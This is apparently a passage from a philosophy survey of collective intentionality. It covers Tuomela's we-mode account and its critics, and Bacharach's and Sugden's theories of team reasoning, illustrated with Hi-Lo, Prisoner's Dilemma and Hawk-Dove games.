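Tuomela calls a group an agent if it can have goals and choose between actions, but he doesn't think it has a mind. Schmitz (2017), in *What is a mode account of collective intentionality?*, collects the relevant passages from the 2013 book. According to these, a group organised for action is an agent when we explain and justify what people do. Causally, it is a social system that works through its members, and only individuals start actions. It has no experiences, and it has intentions only because its members attribute them to it, so it is not literally true that the household intends to paint. Tuomela calls group agents "fictitious" in this sense, though he accepts that groups have real effects.

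Seumas Miller, who defends an individualist theory of joint action, criticizes this position in his review of Tuomela's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He argues that if individuals have real intentions and groups have only constructed ones, then perhaps groups have no intentions at all. He also asks how the reasoning of an "as if" agent could connect with the real reasoning of its members. Tuomela holds that a group's intention never changes without some change in the we-mode intentions of at least some members. Seumas Miller thinks this only states that there is a connection and doesn't explain it.

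Schmitz, in *From we-mode to role-mode*, thinks that Tuomela concedes too much to people who fear group minds. An official who makes a decision in her role isn't pretending to make it. The law may use the fiction that a corporation is a person, but this doesn't make the corporation itself a fiction. In Schmitz's view, a group has no single mind because it has the many minds of its members.

Tuomela's account of joint action may not depend on whether a group can literally choose. If Anna, Ben and Carla all reason as though the household had chosen to paint, this can change what they do, even if a household cannot literally choose anything.

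### The argument from Hi-Lo

Tuomela claims that the we-mode cannot be reduced to even the pro-group I-mode. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Kaarlo Miller and Tuomela (2010) support this with Bacharach's work on games. Bacharach distinguished people who reason as a team from "benefactors", who privately want what is best for the team. Hakli and colleagues match the team reasoners with the we-mode and the benefactors with the pro-group I-mode.

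In their version of Hi-Lo, each player gets 3 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing otherwise. Group utility is the sum of the two payoffs, so it is 6, 2 or 0. A player in the pro-group I-mode reasons like this:

1. You and I each intend to maximise group utility.
2. If you choose Hi, I maximise group utility by choosing Hi.
3. If you choose Lo, I maximise group utility by choosing Lo.
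4. So I will choose what?

She is stuck, because both choosing Hi and both choosing Lo are still equilibria. A player in the we-mode reasons differently:

1. We intend to maximise group utility.
2. Both of us choosing Hi is the only outcome that maximises group utility.
3. So I will do my part, which is to choose Hi.

The we-mode player treats the group as the chooser. The group has four joint outcomes to choose from, and one is clearly the best.

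*Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson 2016) shows that benefactors face the same problem in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in others. With the payoffs in the first section's table, the pair gets 4 in total if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so a benefactor should cooperate whatever the other player does. With Tossut's payoffs, the pair gets nothing if only one cooperates, and the benefactors face a Hi-Lo game.

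Ludwig (2016), in *Methodological Individualism, The We-mode, and Team Reasoning*, finds the contrast between the we-mode player's argument and the pro-group player's argument suspicious. If there is a unique way to maximise group utility, as the we-mode player says, the pro-group player can use that premise too, since both players know that they both want to maximise group utility and can see how to do it. If there isn't a unique way, the we-mode player is no better off. And if "maximising group utility" means different things in the two arguments, the arguments aren't about the same goal.

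In reply, Tuomela revises the pro-group argument. In the new version, if the other player chooses Lo, choosing Lo maximises the group utility *achievable under the present conditions*, which removes the inconsistency. But he also says that pro-group players can never be quite sure of each other, while we-mode players typically trust each other because the group has chosen. If the argument depended on this difference, it would be unfair, because it would assume more trust between we-mode players than between pro-group players.

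Tuomela therefore relies more on a theorem that Bacharach published in 1999. It concerns games in which each player acts as a member of the team with some probability. In Hi-Lo, even when that probability is 1, benefactors have two equilibria (both choose Hi or both choose Lo), while team reasoners have only one (both choose Hi). A benefactor can be certain that the other player wants the best for them both and still not know whether he will choose Hi or Lo.

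The theorem is a real result, but it doesn't establish Tuomela's conclusion by itself. He also has to assume that we-mode reasoning leads to the same choices as Bacharach's team reasoning, and that pro-group reasoning leads to the same choices as a benefactor's. He concedes, too, that his three criteria don't appear in the theorem. It would equally support any reasoning in which the group chooses first and the members follow, even if none of the criteria were met.

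The bigger problem is that an individualist may deny that pro-group players can only ask what to do given what the other does. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Seumas Miller argues that a private person can have preferences and goals about combinations of actions. Each player can prefer that both choose Hi rather than Lo, make that her own goal, and conclude that she should choose Hi. He considers this individual reasoning about a collective outcome. He doesn't explain why a player should adopt that goal if she fears that the other will choose Lo. But a we-mode player faces a similar question if she isn't sure that her partner is in the we-mode.

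*Beyond team-directed reasoning* makes a related case formally. It concludes that choosing the best combination and doing one's part in it leads to the same actions as a certain type of I-mode intention, so an important part of we-mode reasoning can be reduced to I-mode reasoning with suitable preferences. In some situations, pro-group intentions also lead people to cooperate successfully, but this kind of team reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will. The paper proposes a further type, "participatory intentions", which guarantee the best group action whenever either of the others does.

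The argument from Hi-Lo therefore shows that wanting the best for the group isn't enough. A player must also, at a minimum, compare whole combinations of actions and choose her own part in the best one. Whether doing this takes her out of the I-mode depends on how much we allow someone acting as a private person to consider.

### Can ordinary intentions meet the criteria?

Ludwig also has a more general argument that doesn't depend on games. He defends methodological individualism, the view that we can understand social action with the concepts we use to understand individual action. He allows talk of groups, as long as we can describe them without assuming that their members are already set to act together. He objects that Tuomela defines the two modes in a way that rules out reducing the we-mode to the I-mode, and adds that individualism could be true even if that reduction is impossible.

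Ludwig then argues that Bratman's account, or something like it, can meet all three criteria. If Anna, Ben and Carla share an intention in Bratman's sense, each intends that they paint the house through sub-plans that mesh, which satisfies the collectivity condition. Intending jointly involves at least tacitly agreeing on a goal, so each of them acts for a group reason. Collective commitment depends closely on joint intention, so an account of joint intention explains much of collective commitment too. Ludwig adds that a successful reduction wouldn't make we-mode groups any less important or effective.

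Tuomela denies that he has defined the problem away, since he offers only "elucidations" of the modes and doesn't mention the we-mode when he explains the I-mode. He largely concedes the point about the collectivity condition, at least in simple cases, but not about the other two criteria. He argues that the household's plan can give Anna a reason to paint when she has no private one, and that it can change while her private reasons stay the same. An agreement between private persons can give each of them an authoritative reason, but that reason concerns their shared personal goals, not the group as a whole.

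He gives reasons for thinking that collective commitment is also irreducible. A member can't have it alone. It is harder to abandon than a set of private commitments, because leaving normally requires permission, and it leads to less free-riding. A group can also keep its status and goals when its members change. If Ben moves out and Dora takes over his share of the work, the household may still have the same goal, so facts about Anna, Ben and Carla in particular can't define it.

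Some of these reasons are weak. Nobody can be a neighbour alone either, yet being neighbours depends only on where each person lives. Tuomela also accepts that an agreement may bind private persons just as firmly, though he thinks it is unclear how an individualist would explain what an agreement is.

The argument from changing membership is better, especially for large organisations. It is hard to translate "Apple sold a big amount of iPads last year" into facts about particular people. But Bratman limits his theory to small groups, so Tuomela's position is strongest in cases that Bratman doesn't claim to cover.

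Tuomela concedes that private persons can achieve something analogous to the we-mode, and that individualist conditions can imitate his criteria to some extent. But he still thinks those conditions leave out the group.

### How private is the pro-group I-mode?

Tuomela's contrast between the modes also depends on calling the pro-group I-mode "private". Seumas Miller thinks it relies too heavily on this word. Anna's intention "that I do my part in painting the house" is hers, but it isn't private in any ordinary sense, because it depends on the others having similar intentions, is common knowledge among them, and helps to make their activity a joint one.

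He considers two ways Tuomela might distinguish the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode. One is to say that people in the we-mode also act together as a group. But Seumas Miller holds that to act as a group member is to pursue a goal that each person has interdependently with the others, and anyone who contributes to a joint action in the pro-group I-mode already does this. On his view, the members of a we-mode group may be more closely tied together, but the difference would be one of degree.

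The other way to distinguish the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode is to build authority and commitment into the we-mode. If Tuomela stipulates them, an individualist can add moral or institutional duties to the pro-group I-mode too. If he wants to derive them from joint intention, as Gilbert does, Seumas Miller suspects that Tuomela uses "commitment" in two senses. Someone who is just about to act can no longer revise her intention, and is committed in that sense, but it doesn't follow that she has an obligation. The criticism is less damaging where Tuomela claims only the weak practical "ought", but then he has less basis for distinguishing the two modes.

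Seumas Miller also has a moral worry. Tuomela says that in the pure case, members set their private desires completely aside, so they have no incentive to free-ride. But real people can still defect, and a description of their choice that omits this is incomplete. If they couldn't consider defecting, they would have lost their autonomy. Tuomela accepts that members are not fully autonomous, because they have given part of their authority to the group, but he thinks membership also lets them do things they couldn't do otherwise.

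### Mode or subject?

Although most classifications put Tuomela among the mode theorists, it is unclear what he means by a mode. He said in 2013 that the we-mode isn't a mode in the usual sense, as intending and believing are. He also wrote that in the we-mode the intending subject is "we". Seumas Miller concluded that Tuomela had really introduced a new subject, a collective agent, which is no less mysterious than the mode.

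Schmitz asked what happens in a member's mind when she is in the we-mode. The best answer he found in Tuomela's book was that certain thoughts come to mind more readily, such as thoughts about the group's goals or her obligations to it. But this is a difference in what she thinks about, so Tuomela's view would become a view about content, like Bratman's. Schmid (2017), in *What Kind of Mode is the We-Mode?*, argued for a plural subject instead. In a reply that Schmitz quotes, Tuomela accepted that his notion is "primarily a subject account", but added that the subject may be an individual or a collective.

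Petersson shows why this matters for the argument from Hi-Lo. Tuomela's later definition of a we-intention keeps the core of his 1988 analysis with Kaarlo Miller, in which a member intends to do her part in a joint action partly because she believes that enough others will do theirs and that the participants mutually believe this. A player who expects her partner to choose Lo can meet these conditions by intending to do her part in their both choosing Lo. Tuomela's 2013 account adds that she must presuppose that the members collectively accept the goal for the group's interests, but she can presuppose this about Lo too. So his definitions leave out the change of perspective that was supposed to rule out Lo. Tuomela could answer that a group would never accept Lo if the group itself were choosing, but his definitions don't require the group to choose.

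Petersson suggests how to add the missing perspective. Someone who has just spoken to her family on the phone may say "It's raining" and mean that it is raining at home. She doesn't mention her home, but what she says is true only if it is raining there. Similarly, someone who intends to turn a page succeeds only if *she* turns it, though she need not think about herself in forming the intention. Petersson argues that an individual can also hold an intention from her group's perspective. The intention is in her head, but its subject is the group, so it succeeds only if the group acts. On this view, the we-mode requires neither a group mind nor a sophisticated concept of a group.

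### What the theory requires of a member

To act in the we-mode, a person needs a group, or at least other people who think of themselves as forming one. The group must have a goal that its members accept as the group's. She must be able to treat that goal as a reason to act even if she doesn't privately want it, and to work out her part from it. She must also believe that enough of the others will do their parts, and that the participants mutually believe this. By joining the group's collective commitment, she gives up some authority over what she does, and she normally can't leave without the group's permission. Unlike a party to Gilbert's joint commitment, she might not owe it to anyone to do her part.

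For the we-mode to help in Hi-Lo, a player must be able to ask what the group should do before she asks what she should do. Tuomela thinks that people can sometimes choose to take up this standpoint, and that the choice can be rational. Petersson doubts that they can do it at will, since nobody switches from fearing something to hoping for it just by deciding to. He also asks from whose perspective the choice would be rational, the individual's or the group's.

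## How does team reasoning work?

A team reasoner finds the best combination of actions for the team and does her part in it. She can do this without having made an agreement with the other players, or even having spoken to them. A theory of team reasoning has to explain the steps from the question "What should we do?" to her own choice.

The philosopher David Hodgson used Hi-Lo in 1967 to argue that rule utilitarianism does not reduce to act utilitarianism. An act utilitarian chooses whichever of her own acts does the most good, given what other people do, so her theory, like self-interest, does not tell her which option to choose in Hi-Lo. Two rule utilitarians both choose Hi, because they follow the rule that would be best for everyone to follow. In 1980 Donald Regan proposed "cooperative utilitarianism", in which each person should join with whoever else is cooperating to produce the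 best possible results, given what those who are not cooperating do. Susan Hurley argued in 1989 that people should ask which possible agent, whether an individual or a group, ought to act, and then help to form that agent.

The earlier theories were about what people ought to do. In the 1990s, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the idea into accounts of how people reason in games. Bacharach died before finishing his book on the subject, and Natalie Gold and Sugden edited it for publication in 2006. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) sets out the main versions as arguments with numbered premises, called schemata.

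### One argument for "I" and "we"

The simplest schema is for a person deciding alone:

1. I can go left or right.
2. Going left would bring about A.
3. Going right would bring about B.
4. I would rather have A than B.
5. So I should go left.

This is instrumental reasoning, which takes a goal as given and finds the means to it. Gold and Sugden follow Bacharach in calling such reasoning valid if it tends to bring the agent success by the agent's own standard. Here is the same argument with "we" in place of "I", applied to the Hi-Lo game from the first section:

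1. We must choose one of four combinations: both Hi, both Lo, or one of the two mismatches.
2. If we both choose Hi, we get 2 each. If we both choose Lo, we get 1 each. If we don't match, we get nothing.
3. We want 2 each more than we want any of the other outcomes.
4. So we should both choose Hi.

If the argument about "I" is valid, the argument about "we" seems valid too, unless it makes no sense to treat a group as an agent. Gold and Sugden claim only that people can reason in this way, not that groups are agents in any deep metaphysical sense. They say that two strangers who stop to push a car may reason this way even if they never form a lasting group.

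The two arguments seem to contradict each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player should defect according to the individual argument, but according to the collective argument they should not both defect, because both would be better off cooperating. Gold and Sugden answer that nobody can use both arguments at once, because the individual argument presupposes that I am the agent and the collective argument presupposes that we are. A player may feel drawn to both points of view, but she can't use instrumental reasoning to choose between them, just as people can't use it when they don't know what they want.

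### Simple team reasoning

"We should both choose Hi" is still not a decision by either player. To get to one, Gold and Sugden add premises about what the members of the group know of each other. Let S be the group, and let U be a number that measures how good each outcome is for S. A person *identifies* with S if she thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective. A member of S can then reason as follows:

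1. I belong to S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that all its members identify with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that they all want U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that one combination of actions, A, makes U higher than any other does.
5. So I should choose my part in A.

This could happen in an open meeting where someone reads out each premise and everyone accepts it. If the premises are common knowledge, each member can instead go through the argument alone and reach a conclusion that fits everyone else's. The schema also covers ordinary individual reasoning, since S can be a group with only one member.

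In Hi-Lo, the players always get the same payoff, so U can be that payoff. U is highest, at 2, only when both choose Hi, so each player should choose Hi. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, U has to combine two payoffs that may differ. If U is their average, then with the payoffs in the first section it is 2 when both cooperate, 1.5 when only one does and 1 when neither does. Each player should therefore cooperate.

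The conclusion is "I should choose Hi", whereas best-reply reasoning leads only to "I should choose Hi if he will". The member can still be confident that the others will do their parts, because whenever the premises hold for her they also hold for them, so if they are rational they will reach the matching conclusion. But if even one person in S fails to identify with the group, or two combinations tie for best, nobody can draw a conclusion from this schema.

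The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, the payoffs already include everything that matters to a player. If she would rather defect whatever the other player does, then she should defect, by the definition of "payoff". When sensible people cooperate in a game that looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma, the stated payoffs must have left out something those people care about.

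Gold and Sugden accept this for a player who thinks of herself as an individual agent. But they interpret the payoffs in the table as what each player wants *as an individual*, and she may want something else as a member of the pair. Team reasoning does change the payoffs, but only because it first changes the agent from the individual to the pair.

Hi-Lo is the best evidence that changing the payoffs isn't enough to explain why players choose Hi. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explain cooperation by assuming that people dislike being better or worse off than others. But in Hi-Lo the players always get equal amounts, so that dislike makes no difference. Matthew Rabin assumes that people like to repay kindness. But if both players choose Lo, each is doing the best they can for the other given the other's choice, so they are repaying each other's kindness. With either change, both choosing Lo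 is still an equilibrium.

### What if the other player may not be thinking of "us"?

Two strangers playing a game once are unlikely to have common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group. Regan's theory covers cases where members know exactly who is cooperating and who isn't. The cooperators choose the combination of their own actions that is best for everyone, including the non-cooperators, given what the non-cooperators will do. Bacharach called this restricted team reasoning. He preferred a more general version, circumspect team reasoning, for cases where members don't know who the other members are.

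Bacharach thought that whether a person identifies with a group depends on her frame, the set of concepts she uses to think about her situation. If a player's frame includes "we", she sees a problem for the pair; otherwise, she sees a problem for herself. Suppose that each player independently has the "we" frame with probability ω. Players with this frame follow a plan that assigns each player an action to take if she has it. The best plan has the highest expected value of U, given how players without the frame behave.

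Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone cooperator does very badly:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | −4, 5 |
| D | 5, −4 | 1, 1 |

Let the team objective be the average payoff, and suppose that any player without the "we" frame defects. If the plan is for both players to cooperate whenever they have the frame, there are three possibilities:

| Who has the "we" frame | Probability | Average payoff |
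|---|---|---|
| Both players | ω² | 4 |
| Only one player | 2ω(1 − ω) | 0.5 |
| Neither player | (1 − ω)² | 1 |

If the plan is for both players to cooperate, the expected average payoff is 4ω² + ω(1 − ω) + (1 − ω)², which simplifies to 4ω² − ω + 1. If the plan is for both to defect, the average is 1. Cooperating is therefore better when 4ω² is greater than ω, or equivalently when ω is above 1/4. A plan in which only one player cooperates gives 1 − ω/2, which is less than 1.

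The payoff from the plan to cooperate depends heavily on ω. At ω = 1/10 the plan yields 0.94, slightly less than defecting. It yields 1.5 at ω = 1/2 and 3.34 at ω = 9/10.

This calculation covers every case, including those in which a given player lacks the frame. A player who has the frame might instead count only the cases in which she has it. She would then compare 4ω + 0.5(1 − ω) with 1 and cooperate whenever ω is above 1/7. But this second calculation leaves out the cases in which she defects while the other player cooperates, and a plan for both players has to account for them.

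The best plan for the pair may be bad for the member who carries it out. At ω = 1/2, a player who cooperates is equally likely to get 4 or −4, so her expected payoff is 0. If she defected while the other player followed the plan, her expected payoff would be 3.

With the payoffs from the first section, she would cooperate at any value of ω, because the average payoff is higher when only one player cooperates than when neither does. The expected average payoff from cooperating is 1 + ω. She would cooperate even if she were almost certain that the other player would take advantage of her, because his gain counts as much as her loss.

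Members must also know the plan, even though they don't know who else is following it. Gold and Sugden compare them to recruits in an underground political organisation, who know only a few of their comrades but have learned that everyone who joins takes the same oath. Bacharach supposed that someone who comes to see a game as a problem for "us" also gets a sense of how likely other people are to see it that way, and that ω thereby becomes common knowledge among those with the frame. This is a strong assumption, because two people might both think of "us" and still make very different guesses about each other.

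If ω is high enough, players with the "we" frame cooperate and the rest defect, which would explain why many people in experiments cooperate and many defect. Bacharach claimed only that cooperating is rational for someone who already identifies with the pair and wants what is best for it, not that she ought to identify with it.

### Sugden's demand for assurance

For Sugden, people reason as a team in order to benefit each other, so a member shouldn't have to risk being the only one who cooperates. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, takes this to be one of the main differences between his theory and Bacharach's. In Sugden's version, a member reasons like this:

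1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S and acknowledge U as its objective.
3. I have reason to believe that the other members do so too, that they have reason to believe the same of the rest of us, and so on.
4. I have reason to believe, in the same mutual way, that the others endorse this form of reasoning and act on it.
5. We all have reason to believe that A is the only combination that makes U highest, reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on.
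6. So I should choose my part in A.

A person has reason to believe something if she can infer it from propositions she accepts, by rules she accepts. The third and fourth premises are about other people because a player who started from the premise that she herself will cooperate would be assuming what she is trying to decide. She may still have reason to believe that her partner will cooperate, and that he has reason to believe she will, for example if they have played the same game many times and always cooperated.

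The fourth premise refers to the form of reasoning it belongs to, which looks circular. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that comes into force only once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early has committed itself, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others join. Similarly, someone can endorse team reasoning on her own, but she acts on it only when she is assured that others endorse it too.

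People can get this assurance from public commitments, as in Gilbert's theory, or from experience. If strangers in a town generally give directions when someone asks, a newcomer can infer that they would help her too. She still has to decide whether to endorse the practice. Sugden describes team reasoning as a form of reasoning that many people endorse, but he doesn't claim that it is valid for everyone.

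Suppose a player in the last example thinks there is an even chance that the other player is thinking of "us". On Bacharach's theory she should cooperate, because 1/2 is above the threshold of 1/4. On Sugden's theory she shouldn't, because she has no assurance that he will cooperate. She acknowledges the pair's objective, but wants to pursue it only if he does his part.

Gold concludes that team reasoning does not have to involve maximising expected utility. She is responding to Tuomela, who objected that the only group goal Gold and Sugden allow is maximising collective utility. Team members in Bacharach's theory do maximise an expected value, but those in Sugden's theory do not when they are uncertain.

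Sugden's version protects members from exploitation but is less helpful to strangers. Two strangers playing Hi-Lo with no shared experience and no chance to talk would need some other reason to believe that they both endorse team reasoning. Bacharach's members need only an estimate of ω. In Hi-Lo they may hardly need even that, since even a purely self-interested player has no reason to exploit anyone.

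### What should the team want?

Both theories need a team objective, though its importance is easy to overlook in Hi-Lo and the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Bacharach's minimum requirement was that the team should prefer one outcome to another if it is better for at least one member and worse for none. This rules out Lo in Hi-Lo, but it doesn't determine whether one player's gain can make up for another's loss.

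One way to settle that question is to use the average payoff, as several theorists have done, including Bacharach in an early example. Bacharach also suggested, as a hypothesis to test experimentally, that teams follow principles of fairness. He did not require a team objective to be good for every member. He thought group identification might explain why members of nationalist movements are willing to die for their cause, and an objective that protected every member could hardly explain that willingness.

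Karpus and Gold change one payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how far the average can depart from mutual benefit. The row player now gets 5 instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The average payoff is 2 if both players cooperate and 2.5 if only the column player does. A team that maximises the average would therefore have the column player cooperate and get nothing, while the row player defects and gets 5. The column player could have guaranteed at least 1 by defecting.

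Karpus and Radzvilas, in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, propose an objective that avoids this. As Karpus and Gold explain it, their method first rescales each player's payoffs so that the player's worst outcome is 0 and best outcome is 100. It then measures how far each outcome raises each player above a threshold, such as the payoff that the player can guarantee whatever anyone else does. The mutual benefit is the gain that all the players share, so if one player gains 3 units and another gains 2, the mutual benefit is 2. The team should choose the outcome with the greatest mutual benefit.

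In this game, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. On the new scale, that is 20 for the row player and about 33 for the column player. Taking those as the thresholds gives:

| Row, column | Average payoff | Row player's gain | Column player's gain | Mutual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| C, D | 1.5 | −20 | 67 | none |
| D, C | 2.5 | 80 | −33 | none |
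| D, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both cooperating is the only outcome that benefits both players, so on Karpus and Radzvilas's measure the team should choose it.

Another weakness of the average is that it depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. In standard utility theory, the payoffs represent how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, but the size of the units is arbitrary. The row player's payoffs would represent exactly the same preferences if they were all multiplied by 3/5. His 5 would become 3 and his 2 would become 1.2. The average would then be 1.6 if both players cooperated and 1.5 if only one did, so the team would want both to cooperate after all. To use the average, a team has to know how one player's units compare with the other's. This may be easy with money, if the players value it equally, but it isn't easy with preferences in general.

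Karpus and Radzvilas's scale doesn't depend on units in this way, but it still makes an assumption about fairness. It treats the difference between a player's worst and best outcomes as equally important for each player, even if one hardly cares about the game and the other cares a great deal.

Sugden also measures mutual benefit from the payoff that each player can guarantee. He requires that every player get more than this, and that the gain depend on every player's participation. In Hi-Lo, both players choosing Lo passes this test, because each gets 1 and can guarantee only 0. In Sugden's theory, players pursue the beneficial outcome that they have reason to believe the others will pursue. Karpus and Radzvilas's measure, by contrast, favors Hi, giving it a score of 100 and Lo a score of 50.

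Gold's handbook chapter describes a related proposal by Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and others called "virtual bargaining", in which people ask what they would agree on if they could bargain. If the answer is obvious, they can act on it without bargaining. This also puts the members first, since nobody would readily agree to be the one who gets nothing. Theorists will prefer a measure like Karpus and Radzvilas's if they want to explain how people cooperate for mutual benefit, and something closer to the average if they want to explain why people sacrifice themselves for a group.

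### How reasoning makes an intention collective

When a player decides what to do by team reasoning, she forms an intention to do it, which Gold and Sugden call a collective intention. It is a state of her own mind, such as an intention to choose Hi, but she formed it by asking what *we* should do, and nobody can state her reasons without mentioning the group. Gold and Sugden think this account gives Searle what he wanted, a "we" that does not reduce to "I", without requiring a special kind of mental state.

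People can do the same thing with or without a collective intention. Suppose each player in Hi-Lo thinks that the other is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo. Each will choose Hi, because it is worth 1 on average and Lo is worth 1/2. Their choices match, but their intentions are not collective, because each reasoned alone. Their intentions would have been collective if each had chosen Hi as their part in the best combination for the pair.

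The objection that people sometimes form joint intentions without reasoning is a good one if "reasoning" means consciously going through premises. Two people who grab opposite ends of a falling table don't do that. But Karpus and Gold compare team reasoning to what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level of explanation, where a theory describes what a system is trying to achieve and the logic of its answers, but not the steps it goes through. The schemata may then describe people who have never thought about them. But this makes the account of intention harder to test. If two players both choose Hi without conscious thought, an observer can't tell from that choice alone which kind of reasoning explains it.

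### The dispute with Bratman

Gold and Sugden use a game called Hawk-Dove to argue that Bratman's conditions also fit people who are not acting together. Two people come across something they both want. Each can play dove, which means offering to share but backing down if the other fights, or hawk, which means demanding all of it:

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Hawk | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

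Suppose two people playing a hawk-dove game both know that in this game row players nearly always play hawk and column players dove. The row player plays hawk because he expects no resistance, and the column player plays dove because he doesn't want a fight. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it looks more like submission than cooperation.

Gold and Sugden suggest that the two players may still meet the core of Bratman's conditions. The row player can intend that he plays hawk and the other plays dove, believe that this will come about partly through the other's intention, and know that the other sees things the same way. The column player can have the matching intention. On Gold and Sugden's own account, the players' intentions are not collective, because each has only worked out his best reply.

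Gold and Sugden consider several replies that Bratman could make. He could say that his theory is about activities carried on over time, not a single pair of choices. But the same two people could play Hawk-Dove every day, with plans that fit together perfectly. He could also point out that he requires each person to want the other's intention to succeed. In his 1992 paper he adds that each must be willing to help the other in at least some circumstances and respond to the other as they go along, as duet singers do. Gold and Sugden agree that these requirements would exclude the hawk and the dove, but they think the requirements rely on an understanding of cooperation that the theory was supposed to provide.

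Bratman's condition that each person be willing to help the other seems to rule out more than they allow. If the column player intended the outcome in which the other plays hawk, he would have some reason to help the other play hawk. In fact he would prefer that the other fail to do so, since he would then get 2 instead of 0. He intends to back down, but there is little sign that he intends the pair of actions. This explanation needs only Bratman's usual claim that people who intend an end have reason to take the means to it.

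In his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, Bratman objects to explaining shared intention by the reasoning that leads to it. Elisabeth Pacherie defends a related view, on which two people share an intention if they think of themselves as a team and expect each other to do so, each reasons that an action is best for the team, and each therefore intends to do their part. She considers this less demanding than Bratman's theory, and so better suited to young children. Bratman replies that before anyone can say which reasoning may properly lead to a shared intention, "we need to know what work shared intentions do" (quoted in *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention*, Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science).

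Bratman thinks this work comes after the intention is formed, when people fit their plans together, help each other and settle how to proceed. His reply applies to Gold and Sugden too, because their account identifies a collective intention by how it was formed. Suppose two colleagues have matched on Hi for years, and each now chooses it only because the other always does. Both want to match, and each would help the other do it. Bratman has reason to say they share an intention, but Gold and Sugden must deny this because each colleague is only choosing a best reply. Bratman's view seems closer to how people ordinarily talk about such cases, but it doesn't explain how two people without that history could arrive at Hi.

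Gold and Sugden suggest that Bratman's theory of shared intention and the theory of team reasoning may fit together. A shared intention could make two people see painting the house as *their* problem. Team reasoning would then explain how they decide who paints which wall.

### What the theory requires of a member

A team reasoner must be able to think of several agents, including herself, as a single agent. She needs a team objective that ranks combinations of the members' actions, and she must be able to find the best combination and recognise her own part in it. She must also be willing to choose that part because it belongs to the best combination, even if another choice would be better for her as an individual.

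What a team reasoner must know about the others depends on the version of the theory. In the simple schema, it must be common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group. In Bacharach's circumspect version, she must estimate how likely the others are to think as members, and have some idea of what they will do if they don't. In Sugden's version, she needs assurance that the others endorse team reasoning and will act on it, and she can expect to benefit from the result herself.

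Team reasoning does not require a member to owe the others anything, have the standing to rebuke them, or ask their permission to stop. The members also don't need to communicate, as long as each can work out the same best combination of actions. If two combinations are equally good, the members need something more than the team's objective to choose between them.

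## Why should anyone reason as a member of a team?

A player in Hi-Lo who thinks of herself and her partner as a team has a good argument for choosing Hi. But the argument assumes that she thinks of them as a team, so it gives her no reason to think that way.

What causes people to think as a team may differ from what would make it rational. Two strangers at a railway station might begin to think of themselves as "us" because they are wearing the same football scarf, but the scarves would not give either of them a reason to do so. Gold's handbook chapter divides the process into three steps. A person has to notice that she and the others could act as a team, then see this as relevant to her choice, and then act on it. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about whether people choose to take these steps.

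### Seeing the game as a problem for "us"

In Bacharach's theory, people identify with a group only if some feature of the situation brings the concept "we" to mind, and they don't choose whether this happens. He suggested that one such feature is strong interdependence. Roughly, a game has it if one of its Nash equilibria is worse for every player than some other outcome they could reach together. Hi-Lo has this feature because both players choosing Lo is an equilibrium, but both would do better if they chose Hi. So does the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is an equilibrium but both players would do better by cooperating.

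But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma may also see each other as opponents. One may realize that the other could double-cross her by defecting because he expects her to cooperate. Bacharach thought this might stop her from identifying with the pair. As Gold and Sugden explain, he compared the game to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit without being mistaken. Bacharach could therefore say that people who find it obvious that a player should cooperate and people who find it obvious that she should defect are both right.

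People can influence each other's frames. In notes for a chapter he did not live to write, Bacharach imagined someone realising that two people could write a paper together, or walk round the garden, or bring down an appalling government. She might then make a suggestion, such as "Would you like to dance?" Gilbert would treat this question as a first step towards a joint commitment, while for Bacharach it helps the other person see the same possibility. But in his theory, nobody can adopt the "we" frame just because it would be useful.

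So Bacharach explained what causes people to reason as a team, but he didn't think reason could choose between the frames. People always judge outcomes from within one frame or the other, and he saw no neutral standpoint from which to compare the frames. In 1997 he accepted that both frames can come to mind at once, and a player in that position is left without advice about which to use.

The lecture notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science mention two other critics. José Luis Bermúdez raised two "very significant difficulties" for Bacharach's theory in 2020, and Frank Hindriks had already criticised both Bacharach's and Sugden's accounts of what prompts people to reason as a team.

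### Endorsing a practice

Sugden thinks people can choose whether to identify with a group, and then whether to reason as members of it. A person needs some confidence that the others see themselves as members before she can see herself as one, and she needs assurance again before she acts. Even then, Sugden does not think she is rationally required to join in, because he recognises no neutral standard of rationality that could require it.

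Sugden thinks people have reason to endorse team reasoning when everyone who takes part can benefit. He did not require this in 2000, when he thought people could see themselves as members of a team whose objective went against every member's preferences. By 2011, according to Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, he was asking what agreement it would be rational for each person to make if all could be sure that everyone would keep it. Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, then replaced the team's utility function with the members' common interests and allowed members to coordinate by following existing practices.

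But mutual benefit does not give every individual a reason to take part. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who endorse team reasoning get 2 each, and two who reason as individuals get 1 each, so the two have a good reason to endorse it together. But a player who is assured that her partner will cooperate can get 3 by defecting. Unless she already wants to benefit only on terms that everyone could accept, she has no reason to do her part. Sugden can concede this, because he doesn't claim that a purely self-interested person must endorse team reasoning.

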